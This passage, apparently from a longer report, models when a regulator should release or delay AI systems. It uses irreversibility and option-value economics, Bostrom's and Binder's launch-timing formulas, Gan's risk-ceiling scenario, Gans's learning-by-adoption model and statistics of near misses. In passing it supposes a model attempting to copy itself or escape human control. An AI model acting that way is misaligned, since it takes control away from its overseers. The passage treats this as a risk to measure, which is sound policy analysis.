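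Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither of Epstein's conditions. They derived a separate condition under which the irreversibility effect holds. In a working paper with the same title, they also added learning and irreversibility to an existing numerical model of the climate and the economy. For most of the values they tried, countries that expected better information should cut emissions less today than countries that expected none.

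The reason is similar to the one in the safeguards case. A country that has emitted too much can usually compensate by emitting less later. The strict irreversibility in these models is that emissions can't fall below zero, and this matters only if the news is so bad that people would want negative emissions. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, consider such bad news rather unlikely. They think the bigger problem is that high emissions today will force painful cuts later.

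The numerical result comes from a 1990s climate model and can't be carried over to AI, but it does refute the general claim that irreversibility plus learning always calls for restraint. For AI, the comparison depends on whether a regulator that has allowed too much risk can make up for it by allowing less later. It can correct the size of the allowance this way, since approving fewer releases in the autumn keeps the yearly total within the limit, but it can't make up for a dangerous model that is already in circulation.

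### Attitudes to risk and time

Most of the examples so far use only average outcomes. Gollier and colleagues study a decision-maker who is averse to risk. In their model, people consume a possibly toxic product in two periods. Any damage depends on their total exposure, as it does with asbestos. Between the two periods, scientists learn more about the product's toxicity.

The prospect of learning has two opposite effects on consumption today. People will be able to match their later precautions to the real danger, so they have less need to cut back now. But because they will respond to the news, they will sometimes consume much more of the product later. This makes their future look riskier from today's standpoint, which leads a cautious person to consume less now.

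The second effect wins only if people are prudent enough relative to their risk aversion. A risk-averse person prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. A prudent person saves more when future income becomes less certain. If *v* is the person's utility, risk aversion is −*v*″/*v*′ and prudence is −*v*‴/*v*″. Gollier and colleagues find that learning reduces early consumption only if

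prudence > 2 × risk aversion.

For the most common family of utility functions, this means that the coefficient of relative risk aversion must be below 1. Someone with a coefficient of 0.5 would accept a sure income of 93 in place of an even chance of 50 or 150. With a coefficient of 1 they would accept 87, and with a coefficient of 2 they would accept 75. The condition holds only for people who would insist on more than 87. Oddly, this means that in this model a very risk-averse decision-maker who expects to learn more should consume more of the suspect product today.

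Irreversibility hardly affects this result. Gollier and colleagues get essentially the same condition whether or not they let people undo their earlier exposure.

#### The reply from Fisher's side

Fisher, who had helped start the debate in 1974, replied with Narain and Hanemann that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than this literature suggests. They give three arguments, and the third is the most useful for a regulator.

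They first argue that the published conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the effect can occur in a problem that fails them. As evidence, they slightly change one of the benefit functions in a numerical example that Freixas and Laffont built in 1984 to show the effect failing. The effect then returns, even though the example still violates Freixas and Laffont's condition.

Their second argument concerns what counts as flexible. In one of Epstein's examples, a firm buys machinery now and hires workers later, once it knows the price of its product. The prospect of learning the price makes the firm buy less machinery if workers can easily replace machines, and more if they can't. Epstein saw the second result as a failure of the effect. Narain and colleagues disagree. They argue that buying more is the flexible choice in that case, because a firm that can't replace machines with workers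 has a wider range of possible output if it owns more machines.

That is a fair point about the meaning of flexibility, but it preserves the irreversibility effect partly by redefining it. A regulator wants to know whether to use less, and choosing the more flexible option doesn't always mean using less. Similarly, learning raises early use in the safeguards case, but under the reply's definition this isn't a failure of the effect, because early use doesn't restrict the regulator's later choice of safeguards.

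The third argument is about willingness to shift benefits from one year to another. Narain and colleagues accept that the effect does fail in another of Epstein's examples, where a person saves for a later investment with an unknown return. Suppose the investment will, with equal probability, either quadruple the money or lose three quarters of it, and the person may learn which before investing.

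| Person's attitude | Share of wealth saved without learning | Share saved with learning |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts consumption between years easily (coefficient 0.5) | 71.9% | 73.8% |
| Strongly prefers steady consumption (coefficient 2) | 71.1% | 70.3% |

The first person saves more to have money ready for a good investment. The second knows that learning will make the later years better on average, and spends some of that gain now to keep consumption steady. Both changes are small, even though the investment is extremely risky and the information is perfect.

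In standard utility functions, one coefficient controls both risk aversion and the wish for steady consumption, so the table can't show which of the two causes the failure. Narain and colleagues therefore ran simulations with functions that separate them. Learning never reduced saving when people were willing enough to shift consumption over time, however risk-averse they were, but it sometimes did when they were less willing. This supports Kolstad's argument that risk aversion and the irreversibility effect are separate, against the suggestion by Gollier and colleagues that they aren't. The evidence is limited because the simulations cover the savings problem and not the toxic product.

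A regulator that simply adds up benefits over the years has no such preference for steadiness. But a government that needs to show voters some benefit from AI every year resembles the second saver. If it expects research to make later releases safer and more valuable, it may want to bring some of that benefit forward by approving more now. A regulator should state such a preference openly, or it may be mistaken for a conclusion about risk.

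### Benefits that grow over time

Even without new information, a lasting commitment can justify starting on a larger scale. Viscusi (1988), in *Irreversible environmental investments with uncertain benefit levels*, compares an irreversible policy with a myopic one, which considers only the present. He finds that the best scale is at least as large as the myopic one if the benefit per unit rises over time, and no larger if it falls.

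Suppose the best scale for a release is 0.4 this year and 0.6 next year, looking at each year alone, and that being too large is as bad as being too small by the same amount. If the regulator can extend the release later at no cost, it should approve 0.4 now and extend it to 0.6 next year. If another round of approval would be too expensive, it should approve 0.5 now and leave it there. If next year's best scale is 0.2 instead, and nobody can withdraw access, it should approve only 0.3.

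Viscusi also finds that decision-makers still invest less when an investment is irreversible than they would if they could partly reverse it and the costs of expanding it were similar. With a fixed allowance, rising benefits may even be a reason to use less now, since each point used today leaves less for later, more valuable releases.

### Do people respond to expected information?

The laboratory evidence concerns the simplest version of the theory. In the experiment by Rauchs and Willinger that supported Henry's prediction, students made two choices in sequence, the first presented as a choice of portfolio and the second as an investment decision. Rauchs and Willinger examined how the flexibility of the first choice changed when students expected more information before the second. They also talked to the students afterward and ran a separate experiment on attitudes to risk.

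In a companion article, Willinger and Rauchs (1996) analyze the effect without assuming a particular theory of how people decide. They conclude that the effect is also compatible with behavior that doesn't maximize expected utility. So people may respond in roughly the right way to information they expect to receive, even if they don't calculate as the models assume.

Both articles test a prediction of greater restraint. Neither tests whether people would notice when the theory supports less restraint, as it does when safeguards work well or withdrawal is affordable. An official taught to be cautious about irreversible choices could easily apply that lesson to a hosted model with strong safeguards, where expected learning may justify a larger first release.

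## Counting what delay itself makes irreversible

In the examples so far, a regulator that waits loses some early benefit but can still release later. Waiting can also close off choices. Someone who dies this year can't benefit from a medicine approved next year, and a company that loses its lead may never regain it. The state hazard of existing models also continues to use up the allowance during a pause.

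The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made a similar point about precaution in general. Under the precautionary principle, officials should guard against serious harm even if they aren't sure it will happen. Sunstein argues that, taken literally, the principle forbids every option, because every option carries risks and may lead to irreversible losses. It seems to give an answer only when people overlook some of those risks. A regulator therefore can't justify refusing a release just because it can't be undone, or approving one just because deaths during a delay can't be undone. The regulator has to estimate how large and how likely each loss is, and how much of it is really permanent.

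### Permanent losses and postponements

| What delay may lose | Permanent loss | Postponement |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to people who die meanwhile | The years of life that the model would have given them | Benefits to everyone still alive at release |
| A lead over less careful rivals | Months of lead used up while rivals keep working | A later release date, if rivals slow down too |
| A chance of agreement | An offer that lapses, or trust that doesn't return | Talks that the same parties can resume |
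| Safety gained from having the new model | Attacks and accidents that it would have prevented | Safety research that people can still do later |

Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that 170,000 people die every day, which comes to about 15 million during a three-month wait. The regulator should count only the deaths that an earlier release would have prevented, and a better coding assistant would prevent few. If the hope is that AI will eventually cure most diseases, the regulator should estimate how long this refusal delays the cure. The delay may be only a few days if the company keeps improving its models internally. If it is a month, about 5 million people die in that time.

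Selected defenders and researchers can achieve much of the safety gain by using the model before any general release. A regulator that refuses to let a company train the model loses that gain as well.

In Example 2, any deaths that a year's delay causes should be counted in the 20 lost by waiting, and the regulator loses that 20 whatever it learns. If the regulator also loses the chance to release later, it loses the benefit of everything it has learned as well.

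### When a rival may release first

Suppose that a rival releases a similar model during the wait with probability *m*, and that the outcome is then worth 0 to the regulator. If the rival's timing has nothing to do with whether the regulator's model is dangerous, waiting in Example 2 is worth

(1 − *m*)(30 + 60*q*),

and releasing now is still worth 50.

| Detection probability *q* | Value of waiting with no rival | Waiting stops paying when *m* exceeds |
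|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 56 | 10% |
| 1/2 | 60 | 1/6 (17%) |
| 2/3 | 70 | 2/7 (29%) |
| 1 | 90 | 4/9 (44%) |

The 0.43 is the earlier estimate for a test that might arrive late, miss the danger or go out of date. With a test like that, even a modest chance of losing to a rival justifies releasing now.

The length of the wait matters too. If a rival has a 5 percent chance of releasing each month, *m* is 46 percent over a year, so even a perfect test wouldn't justify waiting that long. Over three months, *m* is only 14 percent, and the regulator gives up only about a quarter of the 20.

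A constant monthly chance of losing the lead is too pessimistic for a company that is well ahead. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. If so, a short wait would use up some of the lead without much risk of losing it. Leads between companies may be smaller. Bostrom writes that it's unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is a few months.

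The formula also covers other ways of losing the later choice. Bostrom warns that a moratorium meant to be brief could become permanent, because whoever is in charge can always find a reason to delay the launch again. If there is a 15 percent chance that a rival releases first and an independent 10 percent chance that officials never lift the pause, *m* is 23.5 percent. With *q* at two thirds, waiting is then worth about 54, only slightly more than releasing now.

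#### Does releasing first secure anything?

The formula assumes that releasing now is worth 50 whatever the rival does. But the rival might take over the market next year even if the regulator approves today. The second-period gain from a safe model would then disappear, while a dangerous model would stay in circulation and still cause its loss of 600. Releasing now would be worth only 50 − 90*m*, and waiting would be better for every value of *m* if *q* is above one third.

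Competition is therefore a reason to release early only if being first secures a lasting benefit, such as establishing safety practices that later companies have to follow.

The value of 0 is also an assumption. If the rival's release would do harm worth 60 that an earlier release would have prevented, then with *q* at two thirds, waiting stops being the better option once *m* exceeds 15 percent, rather than 29 percent. Harm that the rival would do either way lowers the value of both options equally, so it doesn't affect the choice.

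### Would a rival stop too?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed that this would be better but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies in this position. Further development raises a company's profits but risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits forever. If another month of development would raise a company's profits by 3 percent and carries a 2 percent chance of disaster, the company continues whatever its rival does. If the month would instead raise profits by 2 percent and carries a 3 percent chance of disaster, the company prefers to stop only if its rival stops too.

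If each company notices at once when the other stops, both stop by the time the risk outweighs the extra profit, because a company that stops then can count on its rival to follow. If they notice too slowly, both may keep going until there is a disaster.

Whether companies stop also depends on trust. Fudenberg and Koh consider companies that already want to stop if their rival will, but suspect that the rival may never stop. With little trust, they always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race on. With high trust, two such companies are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring can even make things worse at moderate trust, because each company is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

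A pause can create a chance of agreement as well as lose one. If rivals can verify the pause, they may stop too, but otherwise it may only give away the lead. Bostrom adds that pausing too early may seem pointless afterward and make people less willing to pause when it would help.

The model applies more directly to training than to release, because it assumes that the danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it. It also assumes that a company that stops can't start again. If a regulator blocks the release of one finished AI system while the company trains the next, rivals have much less reason to stop than if the company had stopped for good.

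### How long would people alive today want to wait?

In one paper, Bostrom argues in detail that delaying superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, itself causes deaths. He compares developing it to risky heart surgery. A patient who refuses the operation will die of the disease, so the fair comparison is between the danger of the surgery and the danger of the disease. He counts only the interests of people who are already alive in this paper.

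His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching now raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This is true for any *x* below 97 percent.

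But the regulator can also launch later. Let *d* be the death rate before the launch (1/40 a year), *a* the death rate after a successful one (1/1,400 a year), and *r* the rate at which safety research lowers the risk of a failed launch. A little rearranging of Bostrom's formula shows that life expectancy is highest if the launch happens once that risk has fallen to

(*d* − *a*)/(*d* + *r*).

If research lowers the risk by 10 percent a year, it is best to wait until the risk falls to 19 percent. If research lowers it by 50 percent a year, it is best to wait until the risk falls to 3.4 percent. Starting from a 20 percent risk, the best wait is about 8 months in the first case and 2.6 years in the second.

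However, a death rate of 1 in 40 a year is too high for judging a short delay. The average person may have 40 years left, but far fewer than 1 in 40 people will die next year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of the world's population. At that rate, the formula gives a threshold of about 6 percent instead of 19 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best wait is then several years instead of 8 months.

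The results also depend on how people value the future, as the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show. Suppose the launch carries a 50 percent risk that research can't reduce. In the simple calculation, it is best to launch at once. If people value each year of life 3 percent less than the one before, it is best never to launch. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, it is again best to launch at once. If research instead halves the risk every year, the best wait is between three and four years in all three cases.

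#### Why Bostrom would pause late

In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study that system. In one scenario, they reduce the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent for the following year, and much less after that. The best pause before launch is then 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5 percent, and 1.3 years if it starts at 20 percent. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly and then take time before launching it.

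Bostrom also adds safety tests whose results can change the launch date. Testing lengthens the average wait in four of eight scenarios and shortens it in the other four, because good results justify launching earlier and bad results justify launching later. It raises the expected value of the outcome by 0.06 to 3.6 percent. Bostrom attributes these small gains partly to his assumption that the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive.

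Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire, though he doesn't recommend a particular policy. For example, a pause could move development into military programs or to less cooperative countries. Computing power could also build up during a pause and cause a sudden jump in capability afterward.

### Binder's earlier model

Bostrom cites a simpler model that Binder published in 2021, which counts the survival of humanity instead of individual lives. Each year of delay carries a risk that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, will destroy humanity, and a successful superintelligence would remove that risk. The best time to launch is when the yearly proportional growth in the chance of success equals that yearly risk.

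If the background danger is *b* a year and research lowers the launch risk at rate *r*, the launch should happen once the risk has fallen to

*b*/(*b* + *r*).

With a background danger of 0.1 percent a year and a launch risk that falls by about 10 percent a year, this is roughly 1 percent.

This is nearly the same formula as Bostrom's, but with a different loss from delay. In Bostrom's model, a month of delay leads to the deaths of about 0.2 percent of the people alive today. In Binder's, with these numbers, it carries a 0.008 percent chance of ending humanity. This difference accounts for almost all of the gap between 19 percent and 1 percent.

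Binder's formula also shows how a government might launch too early. A government that thinks its enemies have a 1 percent chance of destroying it each year would accept a launch risk of about 9 percent. If safety research lowered the risk from 15 to 5 percent, that government would launch, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk was about 1 percent.

### The replies to Bostrom

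In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, which were central to Bostrom's earlier work. In 2003, he showed that even very long delays could be best for humanity if they made extinction less likely. Häggström also thinks Bostrom mistakes people's well-being for what they want. Häggström expects that most people, if asked, would reject even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a life of a thousand years.

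His other main objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Even a correct calculation of life expectancy wouldn't answer this objection, because it doesn't establish who has the right to take the risk.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this view as a whole, but that it may be part of a better one. He added that governments act more as if they cared about current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. The reader answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

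The critic is right, and the difference changes the result. If a regulator values the survival of future generations as much as the extended lives of everyone alive today, adding that value to Bostrom's formula lowers the threshold from 19 to about 10 percent. If future generations count nine times as much, the threshold falls to about 2 percent.

### A ceiling on risk and a deadline for development

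Gan models the danger of losing a lead as a fixed deadline instead of a probability. His regulator promises to keep the monthly hazard under a ceiling and to delay no level of capability by more than 12 months. The deadline applies to every level because a rival could overtake the company at any of them. The regulator must make both promises before it knows how productive safety research will be.

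The scenario begins with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. At full speed this takes 18 months, so the deadline allows 30 months. The final model's hazard starts at 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if the company uses all its computing power for safety research, so reaching the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months.

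That fits within the 30 months, but the company also has to build the models. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, nobody can keep both promises.

Gan's solution is for the company to spend 12 months using all its computing power for safety research, then develop its models at the original pace, a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and safety research can use the rest. Under this plan, the company keeps both promises as long as research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed, a level that Gan calls the productivity bound.

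At that bound, the risk of catastrophe over the whole period is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of services over five years, but all of the value over the first two. The delay therefore mostly postpones the benefits for people who can wait five years, while anyone who can't wait two years loses them entirely. If research is as productive as assumed, a learning period of 7.5 months is enough, and customers lose only 4.1 percent over five years.

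#### When learning first beats learning later

A month of pausing lowers all later hazard but adds a month of hazard from the current model. Gan measures both effects in cumulative hazard, which is 1.386 for a 75 percent risk. At the start, a month's pause with ordinary safety research removes about 0.119 and adds only 0.002. Later, there is less hazard ahead to reduce and the current model is more dangerous, so after month 15.9 such a pause does more harm than good.

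Learning first is therefore better unless later research has a large enough advantage. Stronger models might make safety research more productive, and methods developed on weak models might not work on strong ones. The table shows the best time to start a 12-month pause in Gan's scenario.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start the pause |
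|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 |
| Three times as high | All | 0 |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 |

Even in the last row, the later start lowers the risk by 47.9 percentage points, only slightly more than the 44.8 from starting at once. Waiting to pause could also break the promise about the ceiling, because at full speed the monthly hazard passes it in month 13.1, and a later pause can't undo the excess.

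Gan's main scenario favors an early pause, while Bostrom's detailed version favors a late one, mainly because they make different assumptions about safety research. Gan assumes that this research is equally productive throughout and that all its results carry over to stronger models. Bostrom assumes a burst of progress once the final system exists. A regulator can gather evidence on this by checking whether safety methods developed on older models still work on newer ones.

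Waiting is valuable in Gan's model because research makes later AI models safer, not because the regulator learns something and changes its decision. A regulator that can also respond to test results has a further reason to wait, which Gan's figures don't include.

#### Judgments, not measurements

The inputs to Gan's scenario are the AI Futures Project's judgments. They include the 18 months, the 75 percent, the year a rival would need to catch up, and an estimate that a regime of outside risk assessment would cut the 75 percent to about 40. Gan derives the productivity of safety research from that last estimate, so it is also a judgment rather than a measurement.

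Other estimates of the danger are much lower. Gan cites a forecasting group that puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys in which AI researchers' median answers are between 5 and 10 percent. Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion to the estimate, so a lower estimate doesn't change how productive safety research has to be. If the ceiling stayed the same, the company would need less safety research to meet it. The model also leaves out how a rival would respond.

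A company may be able to reduce the risk without giving up any of its lead. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses the same kind of scenario to study taking the extra computing power for safety research from customers instead of development, so that every new capability still arrives on time. If customers give up the equivalent of about two months of services, the risk falls to 51 percent if it started at 75, or to 14 percent if it started at 25. This reduces the risk much less than spending a year learning first would, but a regulator that fears losing the lead could require it before considering a delay.

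## Deciding when the needed knowledge comes only from release

If the regulator can learn what it needs only by watching people use the model, a year's delay leaves *q* at zero. In Example 2, waiting is then worth 30 and releasing now is worth 50, even without counting the value of what the regulator would learn from the release. Releasing widely and watching closely is a good policy for some harms and a terrible one for others, depending mostly on whether the company can withdraw the model and whether the danger gives any warning.

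### Gans's model of learning by adoption

The economist Joshua Gans developed his objection to Acemoglu and Lensman into a model. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes that people can discover a harm only by using the technology.

In each of two periods, a planner chooses how widely society adopts AI, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (everybody). Full adoption brings a benefit *b* per period. If the AI is harmful, it also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The planner initially estimates the chance that the AI is harmful as μ, and gives the second period a weight of δ relative to the first.

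Let *x* be adoption in the first period. If the AI is harmful, the planner finds out before the second period with probability *x*, so the chance of discovering harm equals the scale of first adoption. If no harm appears, the planner's estimate falls to

μ(1 − *x*)/(1 − μ*x*).

An estimate of 20 percent falls to 11 percent after half of society has used the AI without a sign of harm, but only to 18.4 percent after a tenth has.

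Gans calls a planner optimistic if *b* is greater than μ*d*, which means that adoption looks worthwhile on average even without learning. Otherwise the planner is pessimistic.

#### Reversible adoption

A planner who adopts fully gets *b* − μ*d* on average in the first period and learns the truth. In the second period, the planner continues if the AI is harmless and stops if it isn't. The total is

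*b* − μ*d* + δ(1 − μ)*b*,

which is positive if μ is below (1 + δ)*b*/(*d* + δ*b*).

An optimist would adopt anyway, but a pessimist below this cutoff accepts an expected loss now to find out whether the AI is safe. Partial adoption is never best here. For a pessimist, a small trial has a small expected loss and usually provides too little information to change the later decision.

#### Irreversible adoption

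If nobody can abandon the AI after adopting it, the planner's expected total, assuming that everyone adopts in the second period unless harm has appeared, is

(*x* + δ)(*b* − μ*d*) + δμ(*d* − *b*) × *x*(1 − *x*).

The last term is the value of learning. The planner discovers a harm with probability *x*, but the discovery protects only the 1 − *x* who haven't adopted yet. This makes learning most valuable at half adoption. With less, the planner rarely finds the harm, and with more, few people are left to protect. The best first step is

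*x* = 1/2 + (*b* − μ*d*)/(2δμ(*d* − *b*)),

or full adoption if this comes to more than 1. An optimist therefore starts with more than half of society and a pessimist with less.

A pessimist also has to compare this with never adopting, which is worth zero. If both periods count equally, a pessimist in this model should either take a first step of at least about 41 percent or never adopt.

The table shows the best first-period adoption when *b* is 1, *d* is 4 and both periods count equally.

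| Chance that the AI is harmful | No learning | Learning by adoption, reversible | Learning by adoption, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 28% | 0 | 1 | 0.43 |
| 35% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 45% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pessimist's case for an irreversible first step is weak. At 28 percent, the step gains only about 0.03, compared with 1 from a single period of full, harmless use. At 29 percent, not adopting is better.

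#### The four cases

Gans compares learning by adoption with what he calls lab learning, where tests find a harm with a fixed probability regardless of how many people use the AI. This gives four cases, and he compares each with a planner who expects to learn nothing.

| | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by adoption | Adopt faster | Optimist: slower. Pessimist: faster |
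| Lab learning | No change | Optimist: slower. Pessimist: no change |

The bottom right cell contains the 1974 argument. An optimist who can't undo adoption, and who will get test results whether or not they adopt, has a reason to wait. A pessimist wasn't going to adopt yet, so the prospect of results doesn't change today's decision. In the bottom left cell, early adoption doesn't speed up the results or restrict what the planner can do with them.

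"Faster" and "slower" describe the direction of the incentive, but the incentive doesn't always change the decision. An optimist who can reverse adoption would have adopted fully anyway, and a very worried pessimist still won't adopt at all.

The table of cases is correct, but the 2024 draft makes algebra errors in its thresholds. Its reversible cutoff has *d* − δ*b* in the denominator instead of *d* + δ*b*, which raises the cutoff in the example above from 40 percent to 67 percent. A planner who followed it at 50 percent would adopt with an expected loss of 0.5. For irreversible adoption, the draft gives a first step of 0.83 instead of 0.67 at 20 percent, and a cutoff for pessimists of 33 percent instead of about 29. The formulas here follow from the draft's assumptions. The journal version, *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans 2025),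 draws the same general conclusions, but anyone who wants to quote a threshold should rederive it first.

### Which harms need a release to show themselves?

Lab learning works when a product behaves in use as it did in the test. Gans gives drugs and building codes as examples. Lab learning works less well when people change their behavior in response to the product. AI may make school assessment harder and discourage students at first, then give them personal tuition, and a short trial would miss that later benefit. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a trial but do damage once everyone uses it.

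Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument for general readers, adds misinformation and job losses to the harms considered. It concludes that the reason to pause is to learn during the pause, and that if this is impossible, society should go ahead unless it is "really worried".

That exception matters a great deal here because Gans studies harms to schools and labor markets, which build up gradually enough for governments to respond along the way. He chose these harms because they have precedents in earlier information technology, and he mentions catastrophe only in passing. His result is a good argument against delaying a tutoring product to study its effect on students, but it isn't a reason for a regulator to find out by release whether a model would escape human control.

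A second paper, Gans's *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), has the same limit. It applies learning by adoption to two competing technologies. If nobody uses one of them, the regulator's estimate of its danger never changes, so a ban prevents the regulator from learning whether the ban was needed. Gans finds that making developers liable for harm afterward often works better than restricting them beforehand. But he assumes that the harm is at most twice the gain from one technical advance. A company can't pay damages that far exceed its assets, and the worst catastrophes would leave no survivors to sue it.

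A country can also learn from its neighbors' releases. Gans notes that this usually leads to too little experimentation, because each country would like the others to go first. A regulator whose allowance covers catastrophe anywhere in the world gains less from going second, because a neighbor's release also uses some of that allowance.

### Releasing part of the model in Example 2

Suppose the regulator in Example 2 can give a fraction *x* of customers access to the model this year. If the model is dangerous, the regulator recognizes this with probability *q* before next year's decision. If it recognizes the danger, it refuses to extend access, but existing customers keep the model. Otherwise, everyone gets access.

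The early release gains 20*x*. Next year, a safe model brings 90 on average, as before. A dangerous model that nobody recognizes leads to an expected loss of 60 × (1 − *q*), and one that the regulator recognizes still leads to a loss of 60 × *q* × *x*. Altogether, the plan is worth

30 + 20*x* + 60*q*(1 − *x*).

If learning comes only from release and *q* equals *x*, as in Gans's model, the value is 30 + 80*x* − 60*x*².

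| Situation | Value of releasing *x* now | Best *x* | Value at the best *x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only release teaches, and nobody can withdraw the model | 30 + 80*x* − 60*x*² | 2/3 | 56.7 |
| Tests during the wait also catch half of dangerous models | 60 + 20*x* − 30*x*² | 1/3 | 63.3 |
| Only release teaches, and withdrawal always works | 30 + 80*x* | 1 | 110 |

In the first row, releasing to two thirds of customers is better than both waiting (30) and full release (50). In the second row, the regulator runs a test that catches half of dangerous models whatever *x* is, and early use catches a fraction *x* of those the test missed. The regulator then needs fewer early customers because it has less to learn from them. If tests alone catch two thirds or more of dangerous models, it is best to have no early release.

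The third row is so much better because the regulator loses nothing by learning through release. It gets this year's 20, learns for certain, and keeps the model only if it is safe. This requires all the serious harm to come after the regulator has recognized the danger, and withdrawal to work for dangerous models. If withdrawal fails with probability *f*, the best release is 2/(3*f*), so full release stays best until *f* exceeds two thirds. That is more lenient than the earlier rule for *f*, because here the regulator learns nothing by waiting.

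#### Who gets access matters more than how many

The answer depends on the convenient assumption that *q* equals *x*. Suppose the regulator instead picks 1 percent of customers for their skill at finding faults, and they recognize a dangerous model 60 percent of the time. That release is worth 65.8, compared with 56.7 for giving the model to two thirds of customers at random.

Other dangers appear only when many people or many copies of a model interact. If *q* equals *x*², a release to a tenth of customers catches 1 percent of dangerous models and is worth 32.5, barely more than waiting. The best release then goes to about 80 percent of customers and is worth 53.7. Starting small is a bad choice in this case because it delays the benefits and reveals almost nothing about the danger.

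*The Right Way to Regulate AI*, a newspaper commentary by Gans (2024), recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while people can still limit the damage. Gans's model supports this only for experiments that yield more information than their size would suggest.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) makes a similar distinction for companies that buy AI. Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, treats a pilot as a way to learn, not as a small rollout. A pilot beats waiting exactly when what it teaches is worth more than it costs. In Example 2, a trial that raised *q* from one quarter to three quarters would raise the value of waiting from 45 to 75. The regulator should accept a loss of up to 25 to run it, because without the trial it would release now and get 50. Tewari can cap the loss from a pilot at its cost because a company can always abandon the pilot,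 but a regulator can't assume the loss is capped when the model may be dangerous.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model a regulator who first chooses between immediate release and a sandbox, a controlled trial, and then uses the results to decide whether to release the AI or withdraw it. In their model, this achieves the best outcome for society, but a tax on expected harm doesn't, because developers disagree about the risk and the regulator can't observe what they expect.

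### How much does a quiet record prove?

People learn little about the risk of a catastrophe if they watch only for the catastrophe itself. Suppose each trial has a probability *p* of disaster, and *n* independent trials pass without one. The chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*np*), which falls to 5 percent when *np* is about 3. A regulator who has seen no disaster in *n* trials can therefore say with 95 percent confidence only that *p* is below about 3/*n*.

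If each month of one model in full use counts as a trial, the regulator needs about 30,000 trials without a catastrophe, or 2,500 years of a single model, to show that the hazard is below 1 in 10,000 a month. The allowance of 1 percentage point a year is less strict, at roughly 1 in 1,200 a month, but showing that a model stays within it would still take about 300 years. Twelve months without a catastrophe rule out only hazards above roughly 22 percent a month.

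Running many models at once doesn't help much. The trials have to be comparable, and next year's model will differ from this year's. A thousand companies using copies of one model for a month aren't running a thousand independent trials either, because every copy has the same flaws.

Collecting the evidence would also use far more than the allowance. If the true hazard were 1 in 10,000 a month, 30,000 model-months would produce three catastrophes on average. The first might destroy everything, including the trial. Nobody can learn from a permanent catastrophe and then choose better, so the discovery that Gans's model relies on has no value if it comes from one.

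#### Precursors and near misses

A small release can still provide useful evidence if a dangerous model tends to cause lesser incidents before a catastrophe. Suppose that in a year of full use, the dangerous model in Example 2 has a 60 percent chance of a near miss, such as an attempt to copy itself that somebody stops, and that safe models never have one. A year without a near miss then lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 10 percent to 4.3 percent, whereas a year without a catastrophe barely changes it.

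Near misses are much better evidence of danger than of safety. If they happen once in 100 model-months, the regulator can conclude that the catastrophe rate is below 1 in 10,000 model-months only if it also knows that fewer than 1 near miss in 100 turns into a catastrophe. To learn that from experience alone, it needs about 300 near misses that all ended well, which would take 30,000 model-months to collect, the same number as before.

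The only way around this is to learn from another source how near misses escalate. Evaluators can simulate the same dangerous situation hundreds of times, or engineers can show that several independent safeguards would all have to fail before a near miss became a catastrophe. The regulator can learn from a release which situations to study, and evaluators can then test those situations far more often than they would occur in use. The regulator also has to make sure that someone is looking for near misses and is required to report them, because a company that keeps no logs will record no near misses, however many occur.

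### Two staged releases in 2026

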